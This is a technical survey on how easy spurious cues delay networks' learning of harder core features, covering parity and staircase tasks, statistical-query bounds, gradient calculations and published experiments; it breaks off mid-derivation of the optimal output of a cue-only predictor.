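# How Easy Spurious Cues Delay the Learning of Harder Core Features

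## An easy cue and a harder core feature

Neural networks learn from labelled examples, which usually contain more than one pattern that correlates with the label. Some patterns correlate with it because they are what the label is about, and others only because of how people collected the data. Researchers call the second kind spurious correlations, or shortcuts, and have documented networks relying on them in image recognition, language processing and medicine. A narrower question is how an easy pattern that predicts the label most of the time affects the time a network takes to learn a harder pattern that always predicts it.

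Suppose a network has to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. In its training set, 90% of the 0s have a red background and 90% of the 1s have a green one, with the colours swapped in the rest. Shape identifies the digit in every image, while colour does so in only 90% of them. But colour is far easier to learn, because a single background pixel reveals it, while shape depends on many pixels at once. A network that relies on colour alone will score 90% on images like those in its training set, but 50% on images whose backgrounds are red or green with equal probability. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, used a ten-digit benchmark of this kind called Biased MNIST, named after a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also give the example of frogs, which are mostly photographed in swamps, so a classifier that relies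 on the swamp may misclassify a frog in a desert.

In the digit example, the shape is the core feature, a function of the input that gives the correct label on every example in training and testing. The colour is the cue, an easier function of the input that often agrees with the label in training but need not in testing. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that the field has no canonical definition of an easy feature. The most workable definition is based on training time. One feature is easier than another if a network trained in the usual way learns it in fewer steps.

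If every 0 were red and every 1 green, nothing in the training set would favour shape over colour. But a tenth of the images contradict the colour rule, so a network that used shape would make fewer training errors than one that used colour. It is uncertain how long this advantage takes to make the network learn shape, the harder feature.

### The Boolean version

With images, nobody can say exactly how much harder a shape is to learn than a colour, or make the shape slightly harder without changing anything else. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, therefore replaced the images with strings of bits, each +1 or −1. Most of the later theory uses their construction or a similar one.

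Each string consists of core bits, cue bits and irrelevant bits. A core function maps the core bits to +1 or −1, and its output is the label. A cue function maps the cue bits to +1 or −1. The irrelevant bits are random and are not inputs to either function. Both functions return +1 on exactly half of their possible inputs, so the two labels are equally common.

The standard choice for the core function is a parity, which is the product of k particular bits. A parity of degree 3 is the product of three bits, and it comes out as +1 when the number of −1s among them is even. Its useful property is that partial knowledge is worth nothing. Someone who knows one of the three bits, or two of them, can still only guess the label at 50:50, and this is why the training time for parities climbs so steeply with k. The easiest cue is a single bit that passes through unchanged. With a 3-bit parity as the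 core function, a 1-bit cue and two irrelevant bits, some example strings look like this:

| Core bits | Cue bit | Irrelevant bits | Label (product of the core bits) | Cue and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | − + | + | agree |
| + − − | + | + + | + | agree |
| − + + | − | − − | − | agree |
| − − − | − | + − | − | agree |
| − + − | − | + − | + | disagree |
| + + − | + | − + | − | disagree |

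The first and last rows differ in one core bit and nothing else, and their labels are opposite.

The last step is to make the cue agree with the label at a chosen rate ρ, called the agreement rate. With probability ρ, the sampler draws uniformly from the strings on which the cue and the core function match; otherwise, it draws uniformly from those on which they differ. There are 64 possible six-bit strings, 32 of each kind. At ρ = 0.9, each agreeing string makes up about 2.8% of draws and each disagreeing string about 0.3%, so the counterexamples to the cue can all still appear, but each is nine times rarer than an agreeing string.

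Qiu and colleagues prove three facts about this distribution. First, the core bits taken alone are uniformly random, and so are the cue bits; the correlation is only between the two groups. Second, the data are equivalent to a mixture in which, at ρ = 0.9, a fifth of the examples come from the uniform distribution, where cue and label are unrelated, and in the other four fifths they always agree. Third, the correlation between cue and label is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 here. In the six-bit example, the product of all three core bits has correlation 1 with the label, the cue bit has correlation 0.8, and every other bit or product of bits has correlation 0, so a learner that checks the bits one at a time will find only the cue.

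At ρ = 0.5 the cue carries no information about the label, and at ρ = 1 it is as predictive as the core feature. Values below 0.5 add no new cases, because flipping the sign of a cue that is usually wrong makes it usually right.

Qiu and colleagues also use a second family of functions, staircases. A staircase function is a sum such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new bit, and the label is the sign of the sum. With three terms, the label is a majority vote among three independent ±1 values, so the first bit alone matches it 75% of the time, whereas the first bit of a parity matches its label only 50% of the time. A single bit therefore gives partial information about a staircase's label but none about a parity's, and this difference turns out to matter a good deal. In either family, the experimenter can set the difficulty of the cue and the core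 feature separately, for instance by pairing a 4-bit parity cue with a 10-bit parity core feature, or a 7-term staircase cue with a 14-term staircase core feature.

One limitation of this construction is that the core feature and the cue occupy separate bits, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed in real photographs. Another is that a network can fit the Boolean core function perfectly, whereas in the image data they also tested, the core feature was noisy and the networks never came close to fitting it perfectly.

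### Majority and minority groups

The majority group contains the examples on which the cue and label agree, and the minority group contains those on which they disagree. A predictor that outputs only the cue is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. Its accuracy on the training distribution is therefore ρ, or 90% in the running case. On balanced data, where the cue and core feature are independent, its accuracy is 50%, which is chance level.

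*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of a case where the core feature is the parity, or exclusive-or (XOR), of two bits and the easy cue is a single additional bit. Average accuracy is a poor guide in this field because a network can reach 99% by relying on the cue, without learning anything about the intended task, and only its accuracy on the minority group shows this.

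### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a small network with one hidden layer, usually called a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input bits and passes it on if it is positive; if the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero. (ReLU is the name of this cut-off rule.) The last layer takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the sign of the result is the predicted label. In symbols, with input weights w, output weights a and offsets b, the network computes

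h(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Qiu and colleagues use 100 hidden neurons in their main experiments, enough to represent both the cue and the core feature many times over, at least when the core feature is a small parity such as XOR. Two neurons can output a 1-bit cue, since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. LaBonte and Muthukumar write out a perfect XOR network with four neurons, whose weighted sums are x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2. The difficulty is getting from random weights to the right ones.

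Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The loss used here is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the network's output multiplied by the true label. A large positive margin means that the network is confidently right, and a large negative one that it is confidently wrong. The loss is 0.69 at margin 0, about 0.05 at margin 3, and about 3.05 at margin −3. (Both papers multiply the loss by two, a factor omitted from the figures here.) How strongly an example pushes on the weights also depends on the margin. The strength is 0.5 at margin 0, falls to about 0.05 at margin 3, and approaches 1 for confident mistakes. Examples that the network already gets confidently right therefore have little further influence on it, and much of the argument about cues depends on this.

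Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights in steps. At each step it takes a new small batch of examples (64 in the Boolean experiments of Qiu and colleagues), works out which way to change each weight to lower the batch's loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

In the online setting, every batch contains fresh draws from the sampler, so the network cannot get the minority group right by memorising stored examples. Training for T steps with batches of m examples uses m × T examples, so a feature that takes longer to learn also needs more data. Papers still count online training in "epochs", which normally means passes through a fixed data set. In the Boolean experiments of Qiu and colleagues, an epoch is 10,000 fresh examples, or about 156 steps.

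### Two measures of what the network has learned

The first measure is the core correlation. On balanced data, it is the share of examples on which the network's prediction matches the core feature minus the share on which it does not. It is 0 for a predictor unrelated to the core feature and 1 for a perfect one. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, though Qiu and colleagues describe it slightly loosely as the mean accuracy over the groups. Their threshold for having learned the core feature, a core correlation of 0.95, therefore means an accuracy of 97.5%. One can compute a cue correlation in the same way. It is 1 for a predictor that outputs only the cue, whose core correlation is 0, and 0 for a perfect predictor.

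Core correlation describes only the network's output. The hidden neurons may already compute a core feature, but the last layer may give it so little weight that the cue dominates the output. The second measure, decoded core correlation, tests for this. The experimenter freezes the hidden layer, discards the last layer, fits a new one to predict the core feature from balanced data, and measures the correlation again on other balanced data. Qiu and colleagues do this at the end of every epoch, using up to 2,000 examples for fitting and up to 2,000 for measurement. The same operation is called last-layer retraining when the aim is to repair a network rather than inspect it.

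A network can learn much more about the core feature than it uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on "domino" images, which have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. After training with SGD, accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images was 0.8%, far below chance, because the network was relying on the digit. Refitting the last layer raised this accuracy to 71%. Both measurements are needed to show that the network had learned to tell cars from trucks but made almost no use of what it had learned.

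Decoded correlation shows that information is available in the hidden layer, but not that training on the task put it there. Qiu and colleagues point out that image networks pretrained on a large general dataset often have a very high decoded core correlation before they train on the task.

### One symbol for the strength of the cue

In this area, the same letter can stand for opposite quantities in different papers. Qiu and colleagues write λ for the share of examples on which cue and label agree, as do Vasudeva and colleagues, who reuse their Boolean data. LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the share on which cue and label disagree, which Barsbey and colleagues call ρ. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), which trains on Biased MNIST, uses ρ for the chance that a digit gets its usual colour. With ten digits and ten colours, no correlation there means ρ = 0.1,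 not 0.5.

| Work | Its symbol | What the symbol counts | A 90% cue is written | Agreement rate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues; Vasudeva and colleagues | λ | agreeing examples | λ = 0.9 | λ |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | λ | disagreeing examples | λ = 0.1 | 1 − λ |
| Barsbey and colleagues | ρ | disagreeing examples | ρ = 0.1 | 1 minus their ρ |
| *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* | ρ | images in the digit's usual colour | ρ = 0.9 | their ρ, with 0.1 as the zero point |

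Readers are mostly likely to be misled by statements about trends. "Learning slows down as λ grows" and "learning slows down as λ shrinks" can be the same finding from two papers that define λ in opposite ways. With ρ as the share of agreeing examples, a higher ρ always means a stronger cue.

### Three questions and three answers

The question about time has three parts. Does the cue slow the learning of the core feature, compared with the same task at ρ = 0.5? If so, how long is the delay, and how does it depend on ρ and on the difficulty of the two features? Does the network stop using the cue once it has learned the core feature?

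Researchers hold three broad views on how an easy cue affects the learning of a harder core feature. The first is that the cue delays the core feature, because a network that already gets most examples right from the cue has little error left to drive further learning. The second is that easy features correlated with the label speed up the learning of hard ones, just as learning the early terms of a staircase function helps a network learn the later ones. The third is that the network learns the core feature in its hidden layer regardless of the cue, and the cue does harm mostly by affecting how the last layer weights the two features.

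## Why some features are slow to learn without any cue

To tell whether a cue delays the core feature, we need to know how long the network would take to learn that feature at ρ = 0.5. This baseline varies greatly between core features. For parities, it grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the degree. Two arguments explain this growth, one based on a general limit on learning from noisy averages and the other on a calculation of how strongly the gradient points at the relevant bits.

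### Learning from noisy averages

A parity can be hard to learn even when a few examples are enough to identify it. There are 19,600 possible parities of degree 3 on 50 input bits. Each random example contradicts about half of the wrong ones, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong parity still fits is below one in a thousand. The hard part is finding the right parity without trying them all.

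The search is hard because parities are mutually orthogonal, meaning that any two different parities have correlation 0 on uniformly random bits. For example, the product of x1x2x3 and x1x2x4 is x3x4, because the shared bits square to 1, and x3x4 is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A guess that includes only some of the correct bits is therefore no more correlated with the target parity than a guess that includes none of them.

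The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, turns this into a lower bound. In this model the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of q over the data, with an error of up to τ. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use the model to bound the cost of learning a parity. The argument has four steps:

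1. Because the label is +1 or −1, any query has the form q(x, y) = A(x) + y·B(x). The average of A is the same whichever parity produced the labels. Only the average of y·B(x), which is the correlation between B and the true parity, can help the learner.
2. Because parities are orthogonal, the squares of B's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with B larger than τ.
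3. The oracle may err by τ, so it can simply return the average of A. That answer is consistent with every candidate except the 1/τ² or fewer from step 2.
4. After T queries the learner has ruled out at most T/τ² candidates. There are "n choose k" of them, which for fixed k grows as n^k, so T/τ² must be at least of order n^k.

With 50 bits and τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 candidates. Learning a parity of degree 3 then takes about 196 queries, and learning one of degree 6, for which there are 15.9 million candidates, takes about 159,000.

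### Which kinds of training the bound covers

SGD fits this model because the gradient for each weight is an average over a batch. An average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so 1/τ² corresponds to the number of examples per step. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, state the result for a network with r weights, trained for T steps with gradient errors of up to τ. If

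rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · (n choose k),

then there is some parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the first T steps are completely independent of the parity. A successful run must therefore pay with weights, steps, examples or luck, where luck means accepting a small chance of success δ.

The theorem covers fresh batches, repeated steps on one fixed data set, and batches drawn repeatedly from a fixed data set, so reusing examples does not avoid it. Changing the loss helps little either. Edelman and colleagues assume a loss whose derivative is −y plus a function of the network's output. Doubling the logistic loss gives exactly this form, with derivative −y + tanh(output/2). Other losses can extract extra information when labels take many values, but step 1 above shows that they cannot when labels are ±1.

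The theorem's main loophole is that it lets an adversary choose the error in each gradient, whereas actual training has only rounding and sampling errors. With exact examples, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds a noiseless parity quickly by treating each example as one equation. Barak and colleagues point to a construction by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon in which gradient descent also solves parities, given accurate enough gradients and a very particular network. Very small batches could help such a construction, because the gradient from a single example is not an average and can carry that example's exact bits into the weights.

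Ordinary networks do not seem to learn this trick. Barak and colleagues trained standard networks with batches as small as a single example, and learning times still rose steeply with n and k. The trick also depends on correct labels, because it uses Gaussian elimination. Researchers believe that if even a small share of the labels are randomly wrong, every algorithm needs time that grows like a power of n with an exponent proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

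The bound describes growth much better than it predicts the length of a particular run. A network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has about 5,200 weights, so for a degree-3 parity the theorem stops applying after a single step, even at τ = 1. Predicting how such a network behaves requires looking at the gradient itself.

### How strongly the gradient points at the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues start with one ReLU neuron whose n input weights all equal 1. They use the loss −y × output, which moves the weights in the same direction as the logistic loss does while the output is near zero. The expected gradient on weight i is

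−E[ y · xᵢ · 1(x1 + … + xn ≥ 0) ],

where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. For odd n, the neuron is active exactly when most of the bits are +1. The last factor is therefore ½ + ½·Maj(x), where Maj is the majority function, which returns the more common sign among the bits.

Multiplying y by xᵢ leaves a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant (part of the parity), because that bit cancels, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is not. The size of the gradient on the weight for bit i is half the correlation between this product and the majority function. These correlations are the Fourier coefficients of majority, of order k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones. They shrink as the order rises, because the product of many bits gives very little information about which sign is more common. The coefficient of order k − 1 has size about n^(−(k−1)/2).

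An exact formula exists, which Barak and colleagues take from Ryan O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions. For odd order j, the size of the coefficient is

[ ((n−1)/2 choose (j−1)/2) / (n−1 choose j−1) ] · (n−1 choose (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1).

With n = 101, the last fraction is 0.0796, which is also the whole coefficient of order 1. For order 5, the bracket is 1,225 / 3,921,225 = 1/3,201, so the gradient on the relevant weights is 3,201 times larger for a parity of degree 2 than for one of degree 6.

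| Degree k (n = 101) | Gradient on relevant weights | Gradient on irrelevant weights | Examples needed for the sampling error to shrink to the size of the relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0398 | 0.000402 | about 320 |
| 4 | 0.000402 | 0.0000124 | about 3.1 million |
| 6 | 0.0000124 | 0.00000065 | about 3.2 billion |

The gradient signal, measured as the gap between the two gradient columns, is about 3,345 times larger for degree 2 than for degree 6. The rule of thumb n^(−(k−1)/2) has the right exponent but gives a ratio of 10,201 because it ignores constants that depend on k.

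The last column grows with the square of the ratio, because cutting the sampling error by a factor of 3,201 takes about ten million times as many examples. The inverse square of n^(−(k−1)/2) gives a requirement of about n^(k−1) examples. This agrees with the statistical-query bound, since each example supplies a gradient for each of a neuron's n input weights, so n^(k−1) examples provide answers to about n^k queries.

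A feature that consists of one bit is far easier to learn. Its weight gets a gradient of 0.5, which is 12.6 times the gradient for degree 2 and about 40,000 times the gradient for degree 6. Most of the cues in the Boolean experiments are easy in this sense.

The calculation fails for odd degrees from 3 upwards. The majority function flips sign when every input bit does, so its even-order coefficients are all zero, and for these degrees both gradients are zero at this starting point. Barak and colleagues therefore prove their main theorem only for even k, although networks in their experiments also learned parities of degree 3. They attribute this learning to similar gaps in the gradient at other random starting weights, which they measured numerically for small n but could not prove in general.

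### From a signal to a learned parity

The theorem of Barak and colleagues shows how a network can use the signal to learn the parity. Each hidden neuron starts with random ±1 weights. The first step uses a batch of order n^k and enough weight decay to erase the starting weights, so each weight becomes a multiple of its gradient. In suitable neurons, the k relevant weights end up close to 1/(2k) and the others are much smaller, so the neuron responds roughly to the sum of the relevant bits. The parity is a zigzag function of this sum. To compute it, the network needs k of these neurons with different offsets, and training the last layer finds the right combination. Only about one neuron in 2^(k−1) starts with the right signs on the relevant bits, so the width must grow as 2^k, but it need not grow with n.

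This procedure uses about n^(k+1) examples in total, a factor of n² more than the lower bound. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, close the gap, up to logarithmic factors, with a variant of sign SGD. Sign SGD uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, and this version ignores gradients below a threshold. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at every step. In neurons whose starting signs suit the parity, the gradient update exactly offsets the decay on the relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights get no gradient update and shrink toward zero. In neurons with unsuitable signs, all the weights shrink toward zero. After about k·log n steps, only the useful weights remain. The method uses about n^(k−1) examples in total and 2^Θ(k) neurons.

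The match depends on a less realistic setup. Kou and colleagues replace the ReLU with the activation z^k, which is tailored to the degree of the parity, and they acknowledge that extending the proof to ReLU is difficult. Their method also relies on the relevant features lining up with individual input coordinates. Margalit Glasgow had already reached the equivalent bound in 2023 for ReLU networks trained with ordinary SGD, but only for k = 2. At higher degrees, the proven guarantees for ordinary SGD that Kou and colleagues compare remain well above the lower bound unless the network is very wide.

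### Measured learning times, width and luck

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among n = 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of configuration, parity and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. On these small problems, learning time grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The exponent increased on larger problems, so the agreement with theory may not extend far beyond the sizes they tested.

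The time also varies from run to run. Barak and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the random starting weights and much less on which examples the network then saw. Across a million runs, none finished almost immediately, as a few would have done if SGD were simply guessing subsets at random. (Accuracy stays near chance for most of a run, but the weights make steady progress during that time.)

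A wider network is more likely to contain a neuron whose starting weights make the relevant bits easier to detect. Edelman and colleagues studied networks whose neurons each start with only s of the n input weights switched on. If all the relevant bits are among those s, the neuron's problem involves s bits instead of n. For a parity of degree 4 with n = 101 and s = 21, this happens for about one neuron in 680. By the majority formula, such a neuron's relevant gradient is 11.5 times larger than that of a neuron with every weight on, so detecting it takes about 1/130 as many examples. One such neuron can be enough to reveal the relevant bits.

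Edelman and colleagues' experiments, about 200,000 training runs with widths from 10 to 100,000 and data sets of 100 to a million examples, are consistent with this explanation. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps, even with the usual dense starting weights. Barak and colleagues had found that extra width stopped reducing the learning time beyond a certain point. The two results are compatible because Barak and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, whereas Edelman and colleagues fixed the size of the data set, and a lucky neuron's lower data requirement matters most when the data set is fixed. More data did not always help in the fixed-size runs, and in some narrower networks it lowered the success rate.

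### A scan from degree 1 to degree 20

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, measured how high a degree a small network can learn with a fixed amount of training. They trained a ReLU network with 32 inputs and 64 hidden neurons on 8,192 examples for 200 epochs, with three random seeds per setting. They compared three optimizers: SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients; Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight; and Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices so that no direction dominates the update.

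Unlike the Boolean task above, this one has no irrelevant inputs, so the network does not have to find k relevant bits among n. Also unlike that task, it presents each ±1 factor as a group of noisy numbers. Zhang and Liu hold the total signal strength constant, so the signal in each group weakens as the degree rises. To separate the effect of the noise from a failure to learn, they computed a Bayes reference, which is the expected accuracy of an ideal predictor that knows exactly how the data were generated.

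All three optimizers exceeded 99.9% test accuracy up to degree 6. The table gives mean accuracy (%) at higher degrees and the average number of training examples per combination of signs, 8,192 / 2^k.

| Degree | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon | Bayes reference | Examples per sign combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.13 | 99.61 | 98.94 | 100.00 | 64 |
| 8 | 98.16 | 98.60 | 97.55 | 99.98 | 32 |
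| 9 | 91.95 | 89.47 | 84.60 | 99.93 | 16 |
| 10 | 84.78 | 78.14 | 74.96 | 99.84 | 8 |
| 11 | 63.44 | 55.84 | 52.25 | 99.71 | 4 |
| 12 | 52.90 | 51.90 | 49.92 | 99.48 | 2 |

From degree 13 to degree 20, every optimizer stayed within 0.57 percentage points of chance, while the Bayes reference fell only from 99.09% to 90.46%, so noise explains little of the collapse. The number of sign combinations also reaches the number of training examples at degree 13, which suggests that the size of the data set matters, but Zhang and Liu did not vary it. At degree 11, all three optimizers had between 78% and 80% accuracy on the training examples, far above their test accuracy, which means that much of what the networks had learned did not carry over to new examples.

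The ranking of the optimizers is less certain than the collapse. Muon did best at the lowest learning rate tested at every degree from 7 to 12, so a lower rate might have narrowed its deficit. SGD's best results at degree 11 came in the last 20 epochs, so it may still have been improving when training stopped. Zhang and Liu also chose the learning rates on the same three seeds they report. Even so, SGD beat Adam with no cue in the data on every seed at degrees 9 to 11, by an average of 6.6 points at degree 10. A researcher who changed both the optimizer and the cue at these degrees could not tell which change had caused a delay.

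## First view: an easy cue delays the core feature

The previous section gave learning times for a core feature when the data contain no spurious cue. The first of the three views is that an easy cue makes those times longer, because a network that gets most examples right from the cue has little error left to learn from. Researchers noticed the consequences in trained networks some years before anyone measured the delay.

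### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple features. They considered a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best possible use of it. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In their harder features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line, so a boundary needs several cuts. One data set contained a simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. The networks used only the simple one. Shuffling all the banded features among the examples did not affect the predictions, but shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. When Shah and colleagues removed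 the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the architecture and the amount of data were sufficient to learn them.

In the experiment most relevant here, Shah and colleagues used a cue that was right only 95% of the time, alongside seven-band features that were always right. The networks still relied on the cue alone and scored about 95% on new data, although they had reached 100% with the banded features when there was no cue. This is strong evidence that the networks prefer the cue, but weaker evidence that it delays learning of the banded features, because Shah and colleagues examined the networks only at the end of training. They also used a fixed training set, on which accuracy reached 98% to 99.9%. The networks had therefore fitted most of the examples the cue got wrong without using the banded features, presumably by memorising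 them, which is impossible in the online setting. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold for natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that work of this kind kept to semi-synthetic data because it had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues had already named a possible cause, gradient starvation, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Suppose every example of a class contains feature A, a tenth also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. B's presence then always identifies the class. But as the network becomes confident from A, the gradient on B's weights shrinks, even on the examples that contain both. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that if training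 stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example of the class, its confidence on an example containing only B is at most 72%. They also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. It classified similarly altered test images perfectly but classified 43.2% of unaltered ones correctly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined this effect generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under the logistic loss whenever two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. If high confidence from the cue cuts off the gradient, a penalty on large outputs should restore it, so they tested one. They used a version of the coloured-digit task in which colour agreed with the label 80% to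 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where deliberately wrong labels capped accuracy at 75%. However, they tuned the penalty with access to the test data, which inflates the result. Their proof also concerns only the end of training and applies to the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which the hidden layer barely changes, whereas a network must change its hidden layer a great deal to find the bits of a parity.

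### Measuring the delay

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95 and compared this number with the number at ρ = 0.5. They changed only the cue and kept the network, the optimizer and the core feature fixed, so the optimizer could not have caused a change in learning time. They trained their 100-neuron network online in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a momentum of 0.5 and no weight decay. In the main comparisons they ran each setting 30 times. The parity inputs always had 20 bits, whatever the degree of the cue, so the core parity was equally hard at ρ = 0.5 in every comparison.

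In the Boolean data, the labels and the inputs without the cue bits have the same joint distribution at every ρ. A network trained without the cue bits would therefore take just as long to learn the core feature at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5, so any difference in learning time must come from the cue's effect on training.

Qiu and colleagues found that simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more. They describe the curve of learning time against cue complexity as a concave U. Learning time is short with no cue, which they plot as degree 0, long with an easy cue, and shorter again as the cue gets harder. Even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Parity results varied a lot between repetitions when ρ was high and the cue was itself a high-degree parity. Staircase runs were much more stable and showed the harm from simple cues more clearly, so the pattern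 does not depend on the noisiest runs.

Learning time hardly changed until ρ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cue's gradient has to overtake the core feature's before the cue matters, and that very strong cues are harder to unlearn. When ρ was above 0.9, parity runs also improved much more slowly after the network had begun to pick up the core feature. Yet with an unlimited supply of examples, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly even at ρ = 0.99, where one example in a hundred contradicts the cue.

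With a limited supply, the delay became a lasting loss. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiments on fixed sets of 20,000 and 40,000 examples, and many runs ended with a low core correlation. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. They also built two deliberately hard tests in which the cue was almost as difficult as the core feature:

| Task | Cue | Core feature | ρ | Final core correlation with no correlated cue | Final core correlation with the cue |
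|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 60,000 examples | 10 terms | 14 terms | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Two-part images | truck or car | cat or dog | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.375 |

Balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 78% in the staircase experiment and from 85% to about 69% in the image experiment. These are large losses from nontrivial cues. But the network did not fully learn the core feature even without the cue, so these numbers reflect the effects of both the cue and the small data set.

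Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern on other images, with trucks against cars as the core feature and ρ = 0.95. They tried three cues of increasing difficulty: handwritten 0s against 1s, 7s against 9s, and pictures of dresses against coats. The harder cues did less damage to the final network. Networks first trained on a large general image collection were far less sensitive to the cue's complexity and to ρ. This exception is compatible with a delay, since such networks can often already tell the core classes apart and have less left to learn.

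### Why the network learns the cue first

Qiu and colleagues explain the delay for parities in three steps. They start from Barak and colleagues' gradient calculation for a neuron whose n input weights all equal 1. Each neuron has a twin with the opposite output weight, so the network initially outputs 0 on every input. Every example therefore has margin 0, and the loss has the same slope at each. The expected gradient on the weight for bit j then depends only on the average of y · xⱼ over the inputs that activate the neuron, where y is the label.

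To see how a cue changes this average, write f_c for the output of the core function and f_s for that of the cue. Compared with uniformly random bits, agreeing strings are 2ρ times as common and disagreeing strings 2(1 − ρ) times as common. One expression covers both cases:

1 + (2ρ − 1) · f_c · f_s.

The label y equals f_c, and f_c squared is 1. Multiplying the expression by y therefore gives, for any function F of the input,

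average of y · F at rate ρ = uniform average of [ f_c + (2ρ − 1) · f_s ] · F.

Qiu and colleagues reach the same result by averaging separately over the two parts of their mixture. The initial gradient is therefore the same as if the bits were uniform and the label were the core parity plus 2ρ − 1 times the cue parity.

Let c be the degree of the core parity, s the degree of the cue, and ξ_k the Fourier coefficient of order k of the majority function. As in the previous section, a parity of degree k contributes half of ξ_{k−1} to the weights of its own bits and half of ξ_{k+1} to all the others. The gradients, apart from a common sign, are these:

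| Weight on | Contribution of the core parity | Contribution of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| a core bit | ½ ξ_{c−1} | (ρ − ½) ξ_{s+1} |
| a cue bit | ½ ξ_{c+1} | (ρ − ½) ξ_{s−1} |
| an irrelevant bit | ½ ξ_{c+1} | (ρ − ½) ξ_{s+1} |

Subtracting the last row from the other two gives the gradient signals:

- for cue bits: (ρ − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})
- for core bits: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}).

ξ_k shrinks quickly as k rises, so a cue of much lower degree than the core feature has a far larger signal. With 101 bits, a 2-bit cue, a 6-bit core parity and ρ = 0.9, the cue's signal is about 0.032 and the core feature's is a little over 0.00001, a ratio of roughly 2,500. This lead shrinks as ρ falls, and the cue's signal is zero at ρ = 0.5.

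The second expression does not contain ρ, so a cue of any strength leaves the signal on the core bits unchanged at the first step. The initial gap therefore explains why the network learns the cue first, but not why it then takes longer to learn the core feature. The delay has to come from what happens after the network has learned the cue.

Qiu and colleagues reach that point by adding a threshold to the layer-wise procedure of Barak and colleagues. After the single large step on the hidden layer, they zero every weight whose gradient is below the neuron's average, which leaves only the weights on the cue bits. Training the last layer then gives an accurate predictor of the cue. The number of examples needed grows as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on the degree of the cue and not on the degree of the core parity.

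### The best output for a network that knows only the cue

A network that has access to the cue bits alone cannot tell majority examples from minority ones. Whatever the cue bits are, the label agrees with the cue with probability ρ. The best it can do is output the cue multiplied by some positive number γ, which expresses its confidence. Its margin is then γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, and its average loss is

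ρ · log(1 + e^(−γ)) + (1 − ρ) · log(1 + e^γ).

A larger γ lowers the loss on the majority and raises it on the minority. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

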